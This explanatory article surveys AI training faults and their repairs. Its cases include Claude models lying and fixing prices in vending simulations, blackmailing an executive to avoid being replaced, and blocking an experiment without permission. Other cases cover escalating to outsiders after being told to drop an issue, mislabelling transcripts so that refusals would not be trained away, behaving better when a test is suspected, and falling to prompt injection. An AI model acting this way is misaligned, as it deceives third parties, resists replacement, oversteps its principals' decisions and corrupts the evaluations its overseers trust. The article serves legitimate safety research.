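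One advantage of the patch over the other repairs was that outsiders could examine it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin line, so anyone could give the same tasks to both versions and look for side effects. The forum test is a reason to do so. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten with no system prompt, and "good" ten times out of ten with Codex's full instructions. Those instructions contain much besides the goblin line, so only a comparison with that line removed could show whether it changed the answer.

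A stopgap like this is easier to accept for the goblin habit than for a dangerous fault. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes misreported its own actions and went ahead without permission.

OpenAI retired Nerdy about four months after its first goblin count. A developer that starts training its next model during such a gap risks passing the fault on, even if it later diagnoses the cause correctly. It is unclear whether cleaning the data and removing the reward fixed the habit in models after GPT-5.5. OpenAI's published figures stop at that model, and there seems to be no public count for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, although making one would take little more than a large sample of answers and a word search.

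## Claude Opus 4.8, trained without the data that had taught dishonesty

OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit only after it had begun training the next model. Anthropic concluded sooner that one part of Claude Opus 4.7's training had contributed to dishonesty, and it left that part out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026. Opus 4.8 reported on its own work more honestly than Opus 4.7. But it also lost far more money to swindlers in a simulated business, and in some settings attackers could hijack it more easily with instructions hidden in material it read.

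### Lying to suppliers and competitors

The dishonesty appeared in Vending-Bench, a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long tasks. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, haggles with them, manages stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat. The model's score is the money in its account at the end, and the published score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

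The problem predated Opus 4.7. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena and steered competitors to expensive suppliers, and several simulated months later denied having done so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview fixed prices, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

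Andon Labs could document all this by running the models and reading what they wrote, but only Anthropic could connect it to particular training. It did so in a short passage on Andon Labs' tests in the Opus 4.8 system card. Opus 4.7 had received training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, which Anthropic found had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore removed this training for Opus 4.8. Researchers who try to predict the surprising effects of a dataset have since cited the case.

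The passage doesn't describe the training tasks, how Anthropic scored them, or how it established the link. Anthropic writes only that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect a model's alignment. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. One way to investigate an environment's effects is to read what a model does during training. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, had Opus 4.7 summarise them and flag odd behaviour, and had researchers read the summaries. A review like this could show that lies first appeared in the business tasks, but Anthropic's account of it doesn't mention the business training. As with the goblins, a training run without the suspect part would be a stronger test.

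It is easy to see how such training could teach lying by accident. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward is simply profit, and that inventing a rival offer saves the model an amount g on a purchase. If the grader catches the lie with probability q and then deducts a penalty c, lying raises the expected reward whenever

g > q c.

With g = 20 and c = 100, the model gains on average by lying unless the grader catches more than one lie in five. That would be hard, because the grader would have to check which offers the model had really received. Practice against cheats might make matters worse by teaching the model to treat everyone it deals with as an opponent.

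### More honest reports on coding work

Anthropic measured large gains in honesty. In one test, researchers gave the model a transcript of a coding session with failing tests or missing features and asked it to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 27.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, though the two figures differ by a factor of more than seven. It reports an almost equally large drop from Opus 4.7. In another test, the model had to trace a value through deliberately misleading code. Opus 4.7 took shortcuts and answered wrongly 25 percent of the time, and Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic also reports in its launch post that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment.

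Anthropic acknowledges that the system card's tests of diligence are simple and short, whereas models are most likely to hide problems in long sessions. But Opus 4.8 also did significantly better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of honesty in Anthropic's broader audit, in which other models put it through about 2,600 simulated investigations.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from removing the business training. Anthropic links the removal only to the model's behaviour in Vending-Bench. A habit of lying to suppliers could in principle spread to coding reports, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. But Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in ways not obviously connected with business. On a standard test of social bias, for example, its accuracy on questions whose answer is in the text fell from 81.3 to 72.1 percent, almost entirely because it declined to answer.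 If an unrelated change in training can cause that drop, another could account for some of the improvement in honesty.

### Weaker resistance to hidden instructions

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction placed where an AI agent will read it, such as an email that the agent has to summarise. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction as though its user had given it. Anthropic tested both models with and without safeguards, which include probes, small detectors that watch the model's internal activations for signs of an attack. These are the percentages of single attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting:

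| Setting | Opus 4.7, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.7, safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34 | 7.03 | 0.43 | 2.09 |
| Computer use | 0.46 | 7.14 | 0.61 | 5.11 |
| Web browsing | 40.0 | 31.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

On an older benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with a hundred tries succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, up from 6.0 percent against Opus 4.7. Without reasoning, the rate rose from 4.8 percent for Opus 4.7 to 14.4 percent for Opus 4.8.

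Anthropic overstates the effect of its safeguards when it writes in the card's summary that they close the gap between the two models in practice. In coding, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Opus 4.8 with safeguards than against Opus 4.7 without them. But customers had been using Opus 4.7 with safeguards, and attacks succeeded only about a fifth as often against that version. In computer use, where the model operates a screen, attacks succeeded about eight times as often against the protected Opus 4.8 as against the protected Opus 4.7. When attackers had 200 tries in computer use, the safeguards made no statistically significant difference to Opus 4.8, although a modest benefit would have been hard to detect with only 14 test cases.

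Opus 4.8 does better only in web browsing, and that comparison is tilted in its favour. Professional testers developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on the other models, so the set lacks attacks that would work only on Opus 4.8. In coding, a persistent attacker did about equally well against the two models without safeguards, reaching 57.5 percent of its goals against Opus 4.8 and 60 percent against Opus 4.7 within 200 attempts.

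Anthropic does not say that the missing training weakened Opus 4.8's resistance to prompt injection. The two could be related, since a model that has practised dealing with dishonest people may be warier of everything it reads. But a dishonest supplier is a different threat from an instruction hidden in a web page, and some of the resistance may instead have been lost in reducing false alarms. Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless text for an attack less often, and Anthropic considers this a better balance between robustness and false alarms.

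Opus 4.8 became less suspicious in some settings but not in others. When operating a computer, it refused 81.7 percent of malicious tasks, down from 89.3 percent, because it was quicker to start without asking what a task was for. As a coding agent, it refused 95.1 percent, up from 91.2 percent.

### How much of the lost income the removal explains

Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2 at two settings for how much the model reasons, High and Max. Anthropic reports the final balances alongside those of Opus 4.7:

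| Model | High | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to Opus 4.8 falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse. Andon Labs gives examples of both. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Training in business skills and in handling adversarial agents would plausibly have taught the model to resist scams and negotiate well.

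But some of the failures look like a different problem. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes. Its results were also much worse at Max than at High, whereas Opus 4.7 earned more at Max. Andon Labs points to the model's memory. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when that space fills up, the system compacts the history into a summary that loses some of the detail. At Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and went through more than twice as many compactions, so it may have forgotten more of what it had learned about its business.

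The published balances allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. By Andon Labs' count, Opus 4.8 at High wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at Max, but it still earned about $5,150 less. With both models at Max, Opus 4.8 earned about $7,945 less, so the longer reasoning accounts for about a third of that shortfall. The removal could have caused at most the other two thirds, which also include the effects of every other difference between the models. With both models at High, the shortfall was only $2,184. These numbers are all imprecise, because each average comes from so few runs and no margins of error were published for the balances.

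Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, which Anthropic classes as multimodal. Missing business training probably doesn't explain that, so something else probably got worse too. But Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on several tests of office work. It completed 15.5 percent of the workflows in AutomationBench, up from 9.9, and scored 53.9 percent on a test of financial research, up from 51.5. Those tasks don't involve bargaining with someone who may be lying. If removing the data did harm the model's business sense, it seems to have done so mostly in dealings with other parties.

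Andon Labs could test the memory explanation by giving Opus 4.8 more room before each compaction. Only Anthropic can test the effect of removing the business training, because that would require training Opus 4.8 again with it put back.

### Why Opus 4.8 behaved better

It is also uncertain whether removing the data caused the better behaviour. Andon Labs found no cases in Opus 4.8 of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in recent Claude models. Most of the fault disappeared once the suspected cause was removed, which is evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because so much else had changed.

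Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models did. In one run it noted that an arrangement with its competitors might be collusion, agreed to it anyway, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. Either the removed training was only one source of the behaviour, or a capable model told to maximise profit will sometimes fix prices without being taught to.

Andon Labs also noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it tended to cite fear of the consequences. It would call collusion risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had explained its refusals in terms of integrity. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have built into it.

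This fits Anthropic's training review, which found that in about 0.1 percent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. A model that thinks more about being graded might behave better in Vending-Bench because it expects someone to check, whatever its training in business. Some evidence points against this explanation. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, its behaviour changed only modestly, but they did this in other tests, not in Vending-Bench.

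Anthropic's diagnosis would be more convincing if it also explained why two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, lied and formed cartels. Anthropic named Opus 4.7 only as an example and did not say whether those two had received the same training. If they had, the diagnosis covers all three models, but if not, deception has a second source that removing the training would leave in place.

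### Deception in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5

Twelve days after Opus 4.8, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the deception returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. Andon Labs considered this behavior very similar to that of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

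In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten, so the counts alone are modest evidence of a difference. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordinating prices was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

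Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how detectable an act is rather than how harmful it is. The inequality above predicts this pattern, since training discourages acts with a high q, such as outright fraud, but can reward acts with a low q, such as a bluff.

Fable 5's earnings are evidence against the simplest explanation for its relapse, which is that it still had the old business training. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 came out so close together that Anthropic must have been developing them at the same time, so a correction to one might not have reached the other. But if the old training had caused the lies, Fable 5 would probably have kept the old bargaining skill too. Anthropic reports that its best balance was $5,680, slightly below that of Opus 4.8 and about half that of Opus 4.7. Andon Labs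 also found that Fable 5 earned much less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, so shortening its reasoning did not restore the income.

Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, combined deception with high earnings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it finished a new competitive test with a record average balance of $11,182 and invented bids from suppliers. Because several models competed in that test, the balance is not directly comparable with those from Vending-Bench 2. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned a pact with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that called for them.

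This behaviour is largely the old fault, though its cause may be different. The invented rival offers and the pressure on competitors through wholesale supply are the same tactics that Andon Labs described in earlier models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was already working on new training meant to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. If Opus 5 received that training, it could explain both the model's high earnings and its lies. But Fable 5 lied without earning much, which suggests instead that the tendency to lie has some source besides the training that Anthropic removed. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of the business training each model received.

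The test encourages ruthlessness. When Andon Labs tried Mythos Preview in the Arena, the agents were told that the less profitable ones would be shut down, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*. But a model can do well there without lying. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs' results, claimed in April that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs' later posts partly support him. GPT-5.5 beat both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena and never accepted an invitation to collude in that contest.

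Making a model resist prompt injection does not have to make it less honest either. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resisted injections better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing, and that it was the company's best-aligned model so far on the automated audit. Opus 4.8 lost some useful skill when a single block of training was removed, but a developer may be able to teach the same skill another way.

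Anthropic's later assessments are much more favourable than Andon Labs'. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. The Opus 5 system card has no section on Vending-Bench or Andon Labs, although the two earlier cards covered both. Anthropic later raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than deception in business.

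Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counts. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 define one of the main honesty measures in Anthropic's audit as deception of human users. A model that lies to a supplier to make money for its user does not deceive that user, so it could do well on this measure and still behave as Opus 5 did. The coding tests have the same limit, because they check only what the model tells the person it works for. To find out whether a new model has this fault, Anthropic would also have to count the lies the model tells everyone else.

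## Claude's blackmail in tests, and two ways of training it away

In 2025 an Anthropic test clearly exposed a serious fault in its Claude 4 models, which would often blackmail a company executive to avoid being replaced. Training on similar scenarios nearly eliminated the blackmail, but in Anthropic's experiments it did not reduce misbehaviour in other kinds of test. A good score on the blackmail test therefore became much weaker evidence that a model was safe.

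### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* introduced the test in June 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is changing direction and that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a system with different goals. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair.

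The researchers ruled out gentler options by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson, but Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79 percent. Models from other companies also blackmailed him, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (96 percent), GPT-4.1 (80 percent) and, less often, GPT-4o (15 percent). When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goals, no model misbehaved.

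The scenario is contrived, and Anthropic knew of no similar behavior in real use. It wanted an early warning of what models might do with more independence. It later added scenarios in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for crimes. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave.

### Three explanations, and the evidence for a gap in training

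Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have rewarded bad behaviour by mistake. Training in other skills might have had harmful effects that spread. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its pre-training data, which includes many stories in which AI turns on people.

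Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but the blackmail test puts the model in charge of an email account. The researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail.

Several experiments support this diagnosis. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, although it still misbehaved at a high rate. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude. The blackmail test calls the AI Alex, which may have made blackmail more likely. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, which were not specifically about blackmail, before its chat training. It misbehaved significantly less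 than a copy trained without the stories.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues put a smaller model through a reduced version of the safety training. Misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety rewards had been encouraging blackmail.

There is less evidence against the second explanation. The reinforcement learning in these experiments used tasks that teach harmlessness, so it could not show whether training in coding or other skills had contributed to the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic normally tests a suspect set of tasks by training with and without it, which would be a suitable check here, but they do not report doing this for the skills training. The success of the stories does not rule out the second explanation either, because good examples could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

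The researchers tested the supposed gap most directly by trying to fill it. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to existing harmlessness tasks, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the honeypots improved faster during training. The researchers call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in the paper's introduction, but describe the improvement as "small but significant" in the detailed results. Because they changed the system prompts and added the tools at the same time, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

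### Refusals, reasons and advice

The obvious fix was to train Claude on situations like the test. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypot tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every training example showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation.

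They then changed how the model wrote the examples by adding an instruction to its system prompt. The most effective version described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The researchers again kept only the transcripts in which the model resisted, and deleted the instruction from them before training. The new answers more often explained why the tempting act was wrong, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the opportunity. Misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

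The third dataset, which the researchers call "difficult advice", moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. Claude gives advice in these examples but takes no action itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible.

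| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

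The advice data worked as well as the largest honeypot dataset, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In the last step of making it, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's published statement of Claude's values. Without that step, misbehaviour fell only to 19 percent, so the data's subject matter alone did little.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than giving it examples alone, and that doing both works best. But their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the rewritten answers may also be more careful or better organised. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since the results were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. A stricter experiment would compare equally polished answers with and without the ethical reasoning.

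Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) offers some independent support. The researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, not on how to do the task. Even so, the model behaved less dishonestly in their tests, and internal patterns linked to words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active while it worked.

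### Documents, stories and reinforcement learning

The researchers also tried teaching Claude's character before its chat training. They generated documents that discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and added fictional stories about good AIs. Some stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

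That 19 percent is not directly comparable with the 1 or 3 percent above. It measures only blackmail, in a model that had only light chat training and started from a much higher rate. In these experiments, adding more text kept helping up to about 350 million tokens, so this method needs far more text than training on the advice data does. Its advantage is that neither the documents nor the stories resemble the test.

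The model remembered the constitution less well when the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers. They suspect that models learn facts mainly from documents, and that new claims in a conversation may instead teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

It is less clear how far the models adopted the constitution as their own. Models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, so they had not just memorised the text. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This difference remained even in the finished model Claude Opus 4.5.

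A repair made early in training is useful only if later training doesn't undo it. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model, one without the documents and three with them, and trained all four with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved remained so throughout. This was an easy test, because the researchers had chosen tasks that teach harmlessness. They do not claim that the method would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty scoring in other tasks, which is known as reward hacking.

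They also did not measure most side effects. Their results cover misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution, but not whether the repaired models became worse at coding, refused more harmless requests or lectured users more. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models.

### How training on the test spoiled it

The honeypots test one narrow set of temptations. To see whether the repairs had wider effects, the researchers used an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, a held-out test unlike anything in the training data. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score.

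A repair that improves only the test score can be worse than no repair. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all candidate models have a broad fault, that faulty models fail the blackmail test 90 percent of the time, and that sound models always pass. The chance that a model which passes is faulty is then

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

Now suppose that training on honeypots teaches faulty models to pass 95 percent of the time without removing the fault. The chance becomes

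(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

Before the repair, a pass reduced the risk from 50 to 9 percent. After it, a pass tells the developer almost nothing.

The advice data also has this problem to some extent. The researchers began creating it by describing to Claude the kind of misbehaviour they were worried about. They also tried many datasets and judged them by their honeypot scores, and choosing the one with the best score can favour a dataset that happens to suit the test. The audit is therefore better evidence for the advice data than the honeypot score is.

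### Sonnet 4.5, the production example

Anthropic used the honeypot training in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the expanded blackmail suite.

But the model also remarked much more often that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version, found such remarks in 16.6 percent of its scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4. On honeypots very similar to the training data, the rate was over 80 percent. When the Institute asked the model directly whether a situation was a test, it did no better than its predecessors, so it may have become more inclined to raise the subject rather than better at recognising tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in *Transformer*, described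 the change somewhat differently, saying the model was dramatically better at recognising tests.

Anthropic does not fully know where the habit came from, but suspects that broader safety training on behaviours like those in its tests contributed. Reviewers saw similar remarks during training, mostly in tasks about high-stakes decisions by AI agents. In one, the model wrote that it faced a decision "designed to test my alignment".

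To find out how much the suspicion affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal patterns associated with fiction, fakery and testing. On 100 honeypots, misbehaviour rose from zero to between 8 and 9 percent in the worst case. Suppressing random patterns had no such effect, so the rise was not just due to general damage to the model. Sonnet 4's rate on these prompts was about 11 percent. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only a few percent of the time with suppression, while Sonnet 4 did so more than 40 percent of the time without it. Suppression caused no misbehaviour on the test about framing a user for crimes.

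In 2026 Anthropic returned to the original blackmail scenario with a new way of reading a model's internal patterns. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active in Sonnet 4.5 before it had written a word. Removing such patterns cut explicit remarks about testing from 71 to 3 percent, according to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *No Space Like J-Space*. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

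Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore depended on its suspicion that the situation was not real, though most of the improvement remained when researchers suppressed that suspicion. Sonnet 4.5 also scored more than 50 percent better than Sonnet 4 on the main measure in Anthropic's audit. Given the experiments, the honeypot training probably does not explain that difference, but Anthropic had also changed other parts of the safety training. Kutasov and colleagues add that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

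The UK AI Security Institute built its tests partly on the original blackmail scenario and found that Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. How much that result means depends on how closely the tests resembled the training data. An outsider could easily have misread it, because judging the resemblance requires knowledge of the training pipeline, even if running the tests does not.

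Anthropic has treated these scores inconsistently. It declined to publish full blackmail results for Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised the tests so often, and wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations. But Kutasov and colleagues later listed Haiku 4.5 first among the models with perfect scores.

### Opus 4.5 without the honeypot data

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the honeypot training and included examples of advice to users facing dilemmas. An early version of the model remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 did on being tested, but the rate rose during training and ended up similar to Sonnet 4.5's.

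The better fix may also have had a side effect. Anthropic suspects that the remarks came partly from training the model to think more carefully about why a user might be asking something. A model that has learned to consider users' motives may well consider whether the user is testing it.

The suspicion seemed to matter less in Opus 4.5. When researchers suppressed the related patterns, blackmail rose only slightly and only with some methods, while research sabotage and framing someone for crimes did not change. The methods differed from those used on Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic kept the blackmail suite but stopped using it as its main evidence about this kind of risk.

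Even with the honeypot data removed, later models may have read about the scenario in pre-training, because Anthropic had published it. To rule this out, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pre-training predated the publication. The wider problem of models recognising tests has continued. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model remarks on testing significantly more often than earlier models did, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

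### The failures that remained in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. They adjusted the scenarios until models misbehaved, so the misbehavior rates they measured show that a failure recurs but are a poor basis for ranking models.

In one scenario, an AI laboratory planned an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Opus models told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them.

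In another test, Opus 4.5 discovered that a fictional Anthropic was about to publish a misleading safety claim. It told the company's leaders, who instructed it to drop the issue. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, reminded her what was at stake, and helped her word a question for researchers at other companies. It also warned her several times about the risk to her job.

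The third failure affects the tools developers use to judge repairs. The researchers asked models to decide whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt said the developer would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview then chose the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 74.4 percent of the time. When the prompt instead attached this consequence to the label "compliant", the error rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so the models changed their labels because of the consequences.

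A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 percent, and the model mostly declined to give either label. Keeping the original definition but adding an explicit option to decline also helped, though Claude models still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 percent of cases.

These Claude models acted on moral objections, while the models in the blackmail test were mainly protecting themselves or their assigned goals. Training on ethical reasons might have encouraged the change. Other companies' models mislabelled far less often, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 also intervened in the laboratory experiment, and Anthropic had seen Claude 4 models report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative before it introduced the advice data. Both findings are evidence against this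 explanation. Anthropic already has versions of Sonnet 4 from before and after the advice training, and running the labelling test on both would help settle the question.

Biased labels are a practical problem for repairs of this kind. Claude models wrote and revised the advice data, and a Claude model graded the audit of Sonnet 4.5. A judge that shares the values a repair teaches may miss cases where the repaired model takes those values too far. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it, since GPT-5.5 also mislabeled 11.1 percent of cases.

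## Insecure code and reward hacking, and repairs that hold only in some contexts

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure answers. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them that it was insecure. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault.

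*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One model learned from secure answers to the same requests. Another learned from the insecure answers, but in its examples users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither model seemed to become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the damage. It seemed to matter whether the examples made the assistant look malicious.

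The researchers had chosen the training data, so they knew it caused the behavior. But they did not know why training on insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis, or how to undo the damage.

### OpenAI's search for the mechanism

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the answer inside OpenAI's models. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects also made it broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers had the same effect. A reward score carries much less information than a written example, so they suspected that the training drew on something already in the model.

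To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. The search had four steps:

1. They put 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. For each of 2.1 million features, they computed the change in average activation, Δᵢ = āᵢ(after) − āᵢ(before).
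2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most.
3. They steered the models by replacing the activations h with h + αdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and α sets the strength. A positive α in the original model showed whether the feature could cause misbehaviour. A negative α in a fine-tuned model showed whether suppressing the feature could stop it.
4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

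The researchers named the standout feature the "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on attempts to get round a chatbot's rules by having it play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other nine features involved sarcasm.

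Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad code more likely, and this also brings out the rest of their behaviour. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggests why training doesn't teach only the narrow fault. A model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances. Getting the narrow version required an extra penalty of the kind Zhao and colleagues used to contain the goblin habit.

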